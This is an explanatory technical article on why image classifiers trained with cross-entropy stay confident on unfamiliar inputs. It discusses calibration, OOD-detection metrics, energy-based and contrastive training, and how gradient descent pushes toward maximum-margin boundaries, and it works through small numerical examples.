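# Why classifiers trained with cross-entropy are confident on unfamiliar inputs, and what contrastive training changes

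## What does a classifier's confidence measure, and what counts as out of distribution?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It also outputs a probability with each answer, which people tend to read as a measure of how much they can trust it. This works fairly well for pictures that resemble the training set but can fail badly for pictures of something else. The field of out-of-distribution detection aims to identify such pictures before anyone acts on the classifier's answer.

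*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs that is then shown an aeroplane. The two probabilities must add up to one, so the classifier cannot output "neither". Its most cautious output is 0.5 for each class, but it could output 0.99 for "dog" if the aeroplane shares some feature that separates dogs from cats. This design assumes that no classes exist except the ones in the training data, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the closed-set assumption.

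### From logits to confidence

The last layer of the network produces one unnormalised score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that class $k$ with logit $z_k$ gets

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

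Suppose a network with three classes (cat, dog, rabbit) gives a picture the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.066 if the picture shows a cat and 3.07 if it shows a dog. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training pictures.

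Tripling the logits to 12, 3 and 0 keeps "cat" as the prediction but raises its probability to about 0.9999. The loss falls almost to zero if the picture shows a cat and rises to 9 if it shows a dog. Multiplying all logits by the same positive constant is called temperature scaling, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits leaves every predicted class unchanged. Two networks can therefore predict the same label for every picture while one outputs 94% and the other 99.99% for the same picture, and accuracy alone can't show which probability is better.

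### What "out of distribution" means

Statisticians treat a training set as a sample from a probability distribution over pictures and labels. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The density $p(x)$ describes how concentrated the training distribution is around an input $x$. The chance that a new picture lands in a small region around $x$ is roughly the density times the size of the region. Softmax probabilities instead estimate $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of each label given the picture.

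Low density and being out of distribution (OOD) are closely related but not the same. As Li and colleagues point out, an outlier may come from a low-density part of the training distribution. A hairless cat could be such an outlier, since it is rare but comes from the same source as the other cats.

Density can be defined over a network's features as well as over raw pixels. The network reduces the picture to a feature vector, or embedding, which is the list of numbers in its penultimate layer. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) examined networks whose feature vectors had between 4 and 1,280 entries. Each logit is a weighted sum of the feature vector's entries, usually plus a constant, so anything about the picture that the vector doesn't capture cannot affect the confidence. Some detection methods estimate a density over feature vectors and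 don't use the softmax.

Distributions can differ in more than one way. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to no known class, like the aeroplane. Under covariate shift, the class is known but the input looks different, as in a blurred image of a cat or a drawing of one. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these shifts as independent, using a bicycle as an example of an unknown category and night-time driving as an example of familiar categories under changed conditions. A drawing of an aeroplane would involve both shifts.

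If the training photographs were all sharp, a blurred cat is statistically OOD. Most work on detection aims not to flag it, because a correct answer still exists and the classifier should find it. For this reason, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution. That choice is in some tension with the paper's formal definition, which counts a distribution as OOD when nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. Heavily blurred dogs could also meet that condition, but they are exempt because they still belong to a training class. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) notes that most work has framed the task as detecting new classes, so a detection result from this literature normally concerns this kind of change, called semantic shift, unless its source states otherwise.

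Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, as a fox does for a cat-and-dog classifier, while far-OOD inputs, such as a page of text, plainly differ from them. The boundary is a matter of convention. *COOkeD* (2025) uses "near" for semantic shift alone and "far" for semantic shift combined with a marked covariate shift.

Four image datasets supply most of the evidence on these questions:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, tiny colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and truck.
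- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, spread over 100 other classes.
- SVHN consists of photographed house-number digits.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Whether an input is OOD depends on the training set. An aeroplane, for example, is in-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Researchers therefore train on one dataset and use another as the source of OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, Zhang and colleagues class CIFAR-100 as near-OOD, since both show specific objects, and SVHN as far-OOD. They found ImageNet's 1,000 classes too varied to sort OOD datasets by content, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors did on them. On ImageNet, near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect almost by definition, whereas on CIFAR this is an empirical finding.

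### Calibration, low confidence and ranking

People who call a network overconfident may mean any of three failures, and a network can avoid any one of them but still have another. Its probabilities may not match how often it is right on familiar pictures. It may give high confidence to unfamiliar pictures. Or it may fail to give unfamiliar pictures lower confidence than familiar ones, whatever the absolute numbers are.

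A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. In principle, cross-entropy encourages calibration, because its expected value is lowest exactly when the network outputs the true conditional probabilities. In practice, once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence, as in the example of the tripled logits. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

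How often a classifier is right can only be defined relative to a distribution of inputs, and Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data share one. Calibration on that distribution does not guarantee calibration on others. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an earlier experiment in which calibration error grew as the test images became more corrupted, under several methods of estimating uncertainty. Under semantic shift, such as when the cat-and-dog classifier is shown an aeroplane, every label it can give is wrong. The calibrated confidence would therefore be zero, but with two classes softmax confidence cannot go below 0.5.

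Even on familiar data, a well-calibrated classifier's confidence may not distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, give a medical example. If 70% of a model's "malignant" verdicts are correct, setting the confidence of every such verdict to 0.7 makes them well calibrated but removes any information about which ones are wrong. Low confidence on unfamiliar inputs can be equally uninformative. A cat-and-dog classifier that outputs 0.5 for everything is unsure about aeroplanes, as it should be, but its confidence can't be used to tell them from cats.

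### How researchers score a detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is a number computed for each input, and inputs that score above a threshold are flagged as unfamiliar. The score can be the negative of the softmax confidence or the negative log of an estimated density.

The two most common measures of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random in-distribution one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% acceptance) is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

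An invented example shows how they behave. A cat-and-dog classifier receives 20 photographs of cats and dogs and five of aeroplanes, with these confidences:

| Pictures | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|
| 18 cats and dogs | 0.999 each |
| 2 cats and dogs | 0.992, 0.96 |
| 5 aeroplanes | 0.995, 0.985, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 |

There are 20 × 5 = 100 ways to pair a familiar picture with an aeroplane. The eighteen familiar pictures at 0.999 score higher than every aeroplane, which accounts for 90 pairs. The one at 0.992 scores higher than four aeroplanes and the one at 0.96 scores higher than one, which brings the total to 95 pairs and the AUROC to 0.95. Accepting 19 of the 20 familiar pictures requires a threshold of 0.992, which also accepts one of the five aeroplanes, so FPR95 is 20%. By either measure this is a decent detector, yet the average confidence on aeroplanes is 0.976 and none is below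 0.95.

This happens because both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found something similar in a real network. Their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 83% on uniform random noise, together with an AUROC of 0.99. How much the high confidence matters depends on how it is used. Good ranking is enough for a filter, since the threshold can be set from familiar data alone, but it doesn't help someone who reads "98% dog" off a screen or uses that number to calculate expected costs.

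FPR95 is more fragile than AUROC because it depends on the least confident few per cent of familiar pictures. If the confidence of 0.992 in the table had been 0.965, AUROC would fall from 0.95 to 0.92, while FPR95 would rise from 20% to 80%. Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 100 pictures in 10,000 are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 20% catches 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar pictures, so most of the pictures it flags are familiar.

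Papers also use the same name for two different measures. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it as above, as the share of OOD inputs the detector misses. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their version is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the invented scores, that would be 10% instead of 20%. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

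We can use these measures to check whether better probabilities on familiar data bring better detection. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) trained networks with ordinary cross-entropy and with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. They used softmax confidence to detect OOD images.

| Training set | Test cross-entropy, ordinary → smoothed | AUROC, ordinary → smoothed |
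|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.32 → 0.23 | 0.95 → 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 → 0.43 | 0.84 → 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.98 → 1.58 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

Accuracy barely changed, so the lower loss reflects better probabilities much more than extra correct answers. Detection got clearly worse on SVHN, probably got worse on CIFAR-10, where results varied a lot between runs, and hardly changed on CIFAR-100. In the same experiments, temperature scaling lowered the loss and slightly raised AUROC on all three datasets, so better calibration does not necessarily harm detection. But neither calibration nor detection performance can be inferred from the other. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for medical scans, where the conclusions about OOD detection depended on the choice of score and did not follow from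 in-distribution calibration.

### Two meanings of "contrastive"

Many proposed remedies for overconfidence carry the label "contrastive", and the word covers two different kinds of training.

In energy-based modelling, contrastive training contrasts data with things that are not data. The model gives each input a number called its energy, which is lower for more familiar inputs. For a classifier, the energy is usually minus the log of the summed exponentials of the logits, which is about −4.07 for the logits 4, 1 and 0. A model could lower the energy of the training data by lowering it everywhere, so training also has to raise it somewhere. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a family of methods that lower the energy of data and raise the energy of "negative" samples, and that differ mainly in where the negatives come from. Contrastive divergence, a classic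 member of the family, starts from a training example, takes a few random steps guided by the model, and uses the endpoint as the negative.

Contrastive representation learning contrasts data points with each other. Training pulls the feature vectors of related examples together and pushes those of other examples apart. Related examples may be two altered copies of one photograph or two photographs from the same class. The other examples, called negatives, are real training pictures. For a picture of a cat, they might be pictures of dogs. A 2020 review, *Contrastive Representation Learning*, traces the idea back to the 1990s.

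*Energy-Based Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) explicitly distinguishes contrastive representation learning, which is discriminative because the model has to pick out the related pair among unrelated ones, from contrastive divergence, which is a way of fitting a generative model. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) groups the two together, treating contrastive methods in general as energy-based training in which only the source of the negatives varies. The algebra supports this, but for OOD inputs the source of the negatives is what matters. Negatives that are not data directly affect the model's output away from the training set, at least where those negatives fall. When the negatives are other cats and dogs, the loss never includes an aeroplane, so training can affect the output on aeroplanes only indirectly, through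 the features.

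## What does cross-entropy training leave undetermined?

Real classifiers learn from finite samples, and their training stops short of the lowest possible loss. Even with unlimited pictures and perfect optimisation, the loss would leave a network's output undetermined for some unfamiliar inputs. For others, the loss would determine the output, and the correct output would be near-certainty.

### Where the loss puts its weight

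The expected loss is the average cross-entropy over inputs and labels drawn from the training distribution. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the true label probabilities and $q(y \mid x)$ for the network's. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

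The first part is the label entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$. It is zero when the picture determines the label and positive when the picture is ambiguous, and no classifier can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise. Lucena (2022) derives this split for a finite set of inputs in *Loss Functions for Classification using Structured Entropy* and notes that the divergence term depends on how common each input is.

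An invented cat-and-dog classifier shows the weighting at work:

| Kind of picture | Share of distribution | True P(cat) | Predicted P(cat) | Label entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.45 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Clear dog | 0.45 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Too blurred to tell | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| Aeroplane | 0 | undefined | 0.01 | undefined | undefined |

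The expected loss is about 0.069 of label entropy plus 0.031 of divergence. Predicting 0.5 for the blurred pictures would remove most of the divergence, but predicting 0.5 for aeroplanes would not change the loss, since their share is zero. Their true P(cat) is also undefined, because $p(y \mid x)$ is $p(x, y)$ divided by $p(x)$, and both are zero.

Having zero weight in the training loss can't by itself explain why a network fails on an input. As Lucena explains, nobody knows the true distribution, so in practice training averages the loss over $n$ examples, each with weight $1/n$. Every other picture has weight zero, including new photographs of cats, yet networks label most new cats correctly. Unlimited data would give the new cats weight and still give the aeroplanes none, but with finite data, a network's output on both depends on which of the many low-loss solutions gradient descent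 reaches.

Even where data is plentiful, a low cross-entropy loss doesn't guarantee that the gradients of a classifier's log-probabilities are right. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) constructed a sequence of classifiers whose average divergence from the true probabilities shrinks to zero while these gradients stay wrong or get worse without limit. They added tiny, very rapid ripples to the true probabilities, which keeps the predictions almost right everywhere but can make the direction in which they change from one input to the next badly wrong. They could rule this out only by also assuming that the classifier is smooth, which cross-entropy doesn't enforce.

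### The overall level of the logits

Adding 10 to each of the logits 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier example multiplies every exponential by $e^{10}$, and this factor cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. The probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the energy drops from −4.07 to −14.07.

The amount added can differ from input to input. For any function $c(x)$,

$$\frac{e^{z_k(x) + c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x) + c(x)}} = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

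*Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes the softmax as having one extra degree of freedom. A network could produce higher logits overall for images of cats than for images of aeroplanes, or the reverse, with the same loss. The loss therefore does not tie the overall level of the logits to the density of the training data.

In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) use the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy leaves undetermined, to model the inputs. They treat the summed exponentials of the logits as an unnormalised density over inputs and add a training term to make that density accurate. Without such a term, the level is a by-product of training. It may still carry information, because a network computes all its logits from shared weights and can't shift them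 independently for each input. In *ZeroPoint*, Marín (2026) similarly argues that when detectors that put a threshold on the energy work, they rely on regularities that training happens to produce.

### When near-certainty is the correct answer

The problem so far has come from inputs that have no weight in the loss. In the next example, every input has some weight, but the ideal classifier is still extremely confident far from the data.

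Let each input be a single number. Half the inputs come from class A, a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and half from class B, which has mean 1 and the same variance. The log-odds of B against A are

$$\log\frac{p(B \mid x)}{p(A \mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2} = 2x.$$

A classifier with logits $-x$ for A and $x$ for B therefore reaches the lowest possible expected loss. A classifier whose logit for each class is the log of half that class's density also reaches it. At each $x$, we can turn the first classifier's logits into the second's by adding the same number to both. The table gives the energy for both classifiers.

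| $x$ | $p(B \mid x)$ | Density $p(x)$ | Energy, logits $-x$ and $x$ | Energy, log-density logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.242 | −0.69 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.226 | −1.13 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.027 | −3.00 | 3.61 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | −10.00 | 42.11 |

At $x = 10$ the correct posterior exceeds 0.99999999, although almost no data falls there. In this example, confidence rises steadily with distance from zero while density falls, so the two rank inputs in exactly opposite orders. A detector that flagged low confidence would flag the most common inputs first. Energy is also unreliable as a measure of familiarity. The two classifiers make identical predictions and have identical loss, but if lower energy is read as more familiar, the first ranks 10 as the most familiar input in the table and the second ranks it as the least familiar.

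The result depends on how the classes are arranged. If their means were −5 and 5, confidence would still be lowest at zero, but the density there would be only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.2 at each mean. Low confidence would then identify the empty gap between the classes, but not the sparse regions beyond the two means, where confidence keeps rising as the data thins out.

The loss does determine the answer at $x = 10$, since the density there is above zero, but this hardly matters in practice. The chance of an input above 9 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so even a trillion training examples would probably contain none. A classifier that reversed its answers for all inputs above 9 would raise its expected loss by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. A linear model still gets these inputs right because the line it fits near zero is also correct there, but a more flexible model could give almost any answer.

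### A closed list of hypotheses

The input $x = 10$ is very unlikely under either class, with a density of about 10⁻¹⁸ under B and 2 × 10⁻²⁷ under A. But the density under B is 485 million times higher, so someone who knows that the input came from A or B should be nearly certain that it came from B. Softmax confidence is conditional in the same way. It assumes that the input came from one of the listed classes, and it doesn't measure how well the best of them fits.

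Marín shows the same thing in software that picks an option from a list, such as the right queue for a support ticket. Four options that fit equally each get a quarter of the probability, whether they all fit well or all fit badly. If two options both fit badly but one has a logit 5 units above the other, it gets 99.3% of the probability.

Now add a third source, C, which produces one input in a million from a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 1. At $x = 10$, the probability that the input came from A or B drops to about 10⁻¹². The probability of B given that it came from one of those two is still 0.999999998. Both numbers are correct, and they are the two factors of the probability a user probably wants:

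$$p(B \mid x) = p(B \mid x, \text{known class}) \times p(\text{known class} \mid x).$$

Softmax confidence estimates only the probability of a class given that the input is in-distribution, not the probability that the input is in-distribution. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) uses this distinction to explain overconfidence. Suppose an unfamiliar picture has a 0.1 probability of being in-distribution and a 0.09 probability of being both in-distribution and a dog. The classifier's output for "dog" is then 0.09/0.1, or 0.9. Confidence can therefore be high even when the input is unlikely to be in-distribution, but the example doesn't show that this usually happens. If the second probability were 0.05 instead of 0.09, the output would be 0.5.

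Estimating the second factor requires some assumption about where else inputs could come from. If C had mean −10 instead of 10, an input at 10 would almost certainly belong to B, even though the density of A and B there would be as low as before. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) uses Bayes' rule to show that the second factor depends on both the density of OOD inputs and how often they occur, neither of which the labelled training set provides. Hsu and colleagues therefore say that there is no principled way to learn the split without OOD data. Their method builds a similar quotient into the network as prior knowledge, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the intended split.

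### Is the sum-to-one constraint to blame?

An older explanation is that the softmax itself causes overconfidence. Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018) argued in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* that a network whose outputs must sum to one has to divide its probability among the known classes even when none applies. They hypothesised that the resulting overconfidence is inherent to cross-entropy. Similar claims still appear, for example in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

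Requiring the probabilities to sum to one prevents a classifier from answering "none of these", but it doesn't explain high confidence, because a thousand probabilities of 0.001 also sum to one. Masana and colleagues trained a small network on the handwritten digits 2, 6 and 7 and tested it on four kinds of unfamiliar input. The network correctly gave low confidence to SVHN house numbers, but it was more confident on CIFAR-10 photographs, random noise and other handwritten digits. The constraint was the same in all four cases, so something else must account for the difference.

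Removing the constraint that the outputs sum to one doesn't fix the two-Gaussian example either. Suppose each class had its own yes-or-no output, trained with cross-entropy on whether the input belongs to that class. The best possible output for B would again be $p(B \mid x)$, or 0.999999998 at $x = 10$, and the best output for A would be close to zero. The two would still sum to one, and the output for B would still be nearly certain, because the training data contains only A and B.

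A weaker version of the diagnosis is correct. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so a detector that sees only those probabilities can't use any information in the logits' overall level.

### Do supervised classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues draw the most sweeping conclusion from facts like these. They call the use of supervised classifiers for OOD detection "a wholly misspecified enterprise". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

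1. Detection asks whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. Training a classifier only improves its ability to tell the known classes apart.
3. The network therefore has no need to learn features that would distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, unless those features also separate the known classes.
4. Softmax confidence reflects uncertainty about which known label applies, and distance between feature vectors reflects how unusual the network's representation of the input is. Neither is the probability that the input came from elsewhere.
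5. Familiar inputs can be ambiguous and unfamiliar ones can get confident labels, so these quantities will sometimes give the wrong verdict.
6. More data, larger models and better estimates of uncertainty leave this mismatch in place.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the fourth follows from the closed-list argument. To support the third, Li and colleagues trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then showed it dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and a detector based on feature distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. To support the fifth, they used ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. These photographs are in-distribution but have ambiguous labels. Uncertainty scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

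The sixth premise is weaker. Part of the case for it concerns Bayesian methods, which keep a distribution over possible network weights and measure how much the resulting predictions disagree. Li and colleagues argue that with infinite in-distribution data this distribution collapses to a point and the disagreement vanishes, even though OOD inputs still exist. That holds for models whose weights the data can determine uniquely, such as the single linear layer in their demonstration, but not in general. A flexible enough model contains many functions that agree wherever there is training data and disagree elsewhere, and these all have the same expected loss. The predictions for aeroplanes could therefore still disagree, however many images of cats and dogs the model is trained on.

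They also call some of the error irreducible. To estimate it, they train a linear classifier on the network's feature vectors for both familiar and OOD pictures and measure how often it fails to tell them apart. This estimate describes one particular network, and another trained with the same loss may have better features. Their own measurements show that this error shrinks with scale, though slowly.

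The main reply to the thesis is that a score can help predict whether an input is unfamiliar without measuring unfamiliarity, just as shoe size predicts age quite well among children without measuring it. Pearce and colleagues had found this kind of correlation in classifiers four years earlier, when softmax confidence detected OOD images with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99. Li and colleagues accept that such methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that simple confidence scores remain highly competitive.

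The weakness of this reply is that a correlation can disappear when conditions change. Shoe size is a poor predictor of age among adults, and confidence that detects inputs between two distant classes fails when the classes overlap. Pearce and colleagues studied OOD images from unrelated datasets and cautioned that confidence may work less well on other kinds. But Li and colleagues' standard, estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, requires a description of that distribution, which is usually unavailable. Almost any practical detector therefore has to rely on a proxy, so showing that softmax confidence is a proxy doesn't settle whether to use it.

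The thesis establishes that low cross-entropy does not guarantee that a classifier can detect unfamiliar inputs. When confidence does fall on such inputs, the cause must be the data, the architecture or the particular solution that gradient descent finds.

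## How does a maximum-margin boundary differ from one based on density?

Many boundaries can separate the same training data with almost no loss. For linear classifiers, gradient descent provably approaches the boundary with the largest margin, meaning that its nearest training points are as far away as possible. That boundary can be unaffected by most of the data, whereas a boundary computed from the density of each class usually depends on all of it.

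Seven points on a line show the difference. Class A has the points −3, −2 and −1, and class B has 1, 9, 10 and 11.

### Why the weights keep growing

The simplest classifier for these points has a single weight $w$ and gives an input $x$ log-odds of $wx$ in favour of B, so $P(B \mid x) = 1/(1+e^{-wx})$. Any positive $w$ classifies all seven points correctly. The cross-entropy of a point at distance $d$ from zero is $\log(1+e^{-wd})$, which shrinks as $w$ grows but never reaches zero. Doubling $w$ therefore lowers the training loss without changing any predicted label, and no finite weight minimises the loss.

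The same is true of any linearly separable dataset, meaning one whose classes a straight line or flat plane can separate. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent on such data drives the loss to zero and the weights to infinity. If a vector separates the classes, every training example pushes the weights at least partly in that vector's direction, so the pushes can't cancel and the gradient is never zero at finite weights. But with small enough steps, gradient descent on a smooth loss must approach a zero gradient, which is possible only if the weights grow without limit.

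Their main theorem gives the direction as well. After $t$ steps, the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example is $1/\|\hat w\|$, so the shortest such vector has the largest margin. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than $\log\log t$, so the first term eventually sets the direction. Soudry and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

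The nearest points determine the boundary because each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the probability the model still gives to the wrong class. For large $w$, this probability is about $e^{-wd}$, which falls much faster for distant points as $w$ grows. The table shows the seven-point example for increasing values of $w$.

| $w$ | Average loss | Share of gradient from −1 and 1 | $P(B)$ at $x = 5$ |
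|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 58% | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.0019 | 99% | 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

At the start the distant points dominate, because the contribution also scales with $x$ itself. By $w = 5$ they hardly matter.

With a single weight, the boundary has to be at zero. Adding an intercept $b$, so that the log-odds are $wx + b$, lets it move. If it drifts towards 1, the loss on that point rises above the loss on −1 and the gradient pushes the boundary back. The limit is again zero, and it would stay there if we moved 9, 10 and 11 to 900, 1,000 and 1,100, or added a million more points at 10. (Soudry and colleagues note that with an intercept, gradient descent minimises $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, which in general gives a slightly different boundary from the textbook maximum margin. Here the two agree.)

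Training converges to this boundary very slowly. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the error in the weights' direction falls only like $1/\log t$. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network became much more confident in its remaining mistakes.

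### From linear classifiers to networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, have this property if they have no bias terms, and $L$ is then the number of layers. The proof also assumes that the training loss at some point becomes low enough that every training example is classified correctly. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

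Under these assumptions, the norm of the weights $\theta$ grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$. The output scales with the $L$-th power of that norm, so the logits still grow like $\log t$, whatever the depth. Lyu and Li also define a normalised margin, which is the smallest difference on the training set between the correct logit and the largest incorrect one, divided by $\|\theta\|^L$. A smoothed version of this margin never decreases once the loss is low enough.

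This is weaker than the linear result in two ways. First, the limit satisfies the KKT conditions, which are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum of this problem. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that a layer's weights can be locally optimal without being globally optimal. Second, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) stresses, this margin is maximised in weight space, not input space. A larger normalised margin raises a lower bound on the distance between training pictures and the boundary, but doesn't necessarily increase the distance itself.

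The theory also describes a stage that ordinary training barely reaches. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, and the normalised margin reached only about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below $10^{-800}$.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers more realistic networks than earlier work, including those with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and a wider range of activations. But its result applies only after training loss has fallen even lower than earlier work required.

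The choice of optimiser matters more. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Gronich and Vardi (2026) show in *Watch Your Step* that the margin Adam favours depends on the learning rate schedule. If the rate decays fast enough, Adam favours a margin measured relative to the largest single weight instead of the Euclidean norm. At a constant rate in linear networks with more than two layers, it does not maximise any fixed margin of the usual kind, and its final solution depends on the initial weights. An older proof had found that Adam favours the same margin as gradient descent, but *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this proof let a small stability constant dominate Adam's updates, which makes Adam behave like gradient descent.

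Plain gradient descent doesn't always find a large margin in practice. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that, on synthetic Gaussian clusters, gradient descent gave a two-layer ReLU network a straight boundary with a suboptimal margin. Adam produced a curved boundary closer to the best possible.

Logit growth seems the more robust of the two effects. In Gronich and Vardi's constant-rate setting, the smallest lead that any correct answer has even grows in proportion to $t$ rather than $\log t$. Their analysis is also idealised, because it treats training as continuous and removes the stability constant.

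### Boundaries computed from densities

A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression, models $p(y \mid x)$ directly. A generative classifier models the joint distribution $p(x, y)$, usually through a density for each class, and then applies Bayes' rule. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) pair classifiers of the two kinds that share a form but are fitted differently, such as logistic regression and a model that gives each class a Gaussian density.

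For the seven points, suppose both Gaussians have the same variance and the classes are equally likely. The means are −2 and 7.75, and the pooled variance is 9.25. The log-odds are then

$$\log\frac{P(B \mid x)}{P(A \mid x)} = \frac{9.75}{9.25}\,(x - 2.875).$$

This is a straight line in $x$, as in logistic regression, but the boundary is at 2.875, halfway between the means. The classifier therefore puts the point 1 in class A. Every training point affects this boundary, so moving 9, 10 and 11 further to the right would move the boundary to the right too.

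Whether that is a mistake depends on where the data came from. If the point 1 is mislabelled or an outlier, 2.875 may well be the better boundary for new data. If B really has a second cluster around 1, the single Gaussian is the wrong model. Ng and Jordan found a similar trade-off between logistic regression and naive Bayes, a generative model that treats the inputs as independent within each class. With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate. But under suitable conditions, the number of examples naive Bayes needs to get close to its own best accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, whereas logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs. Their 15 experiments broadly supported this.

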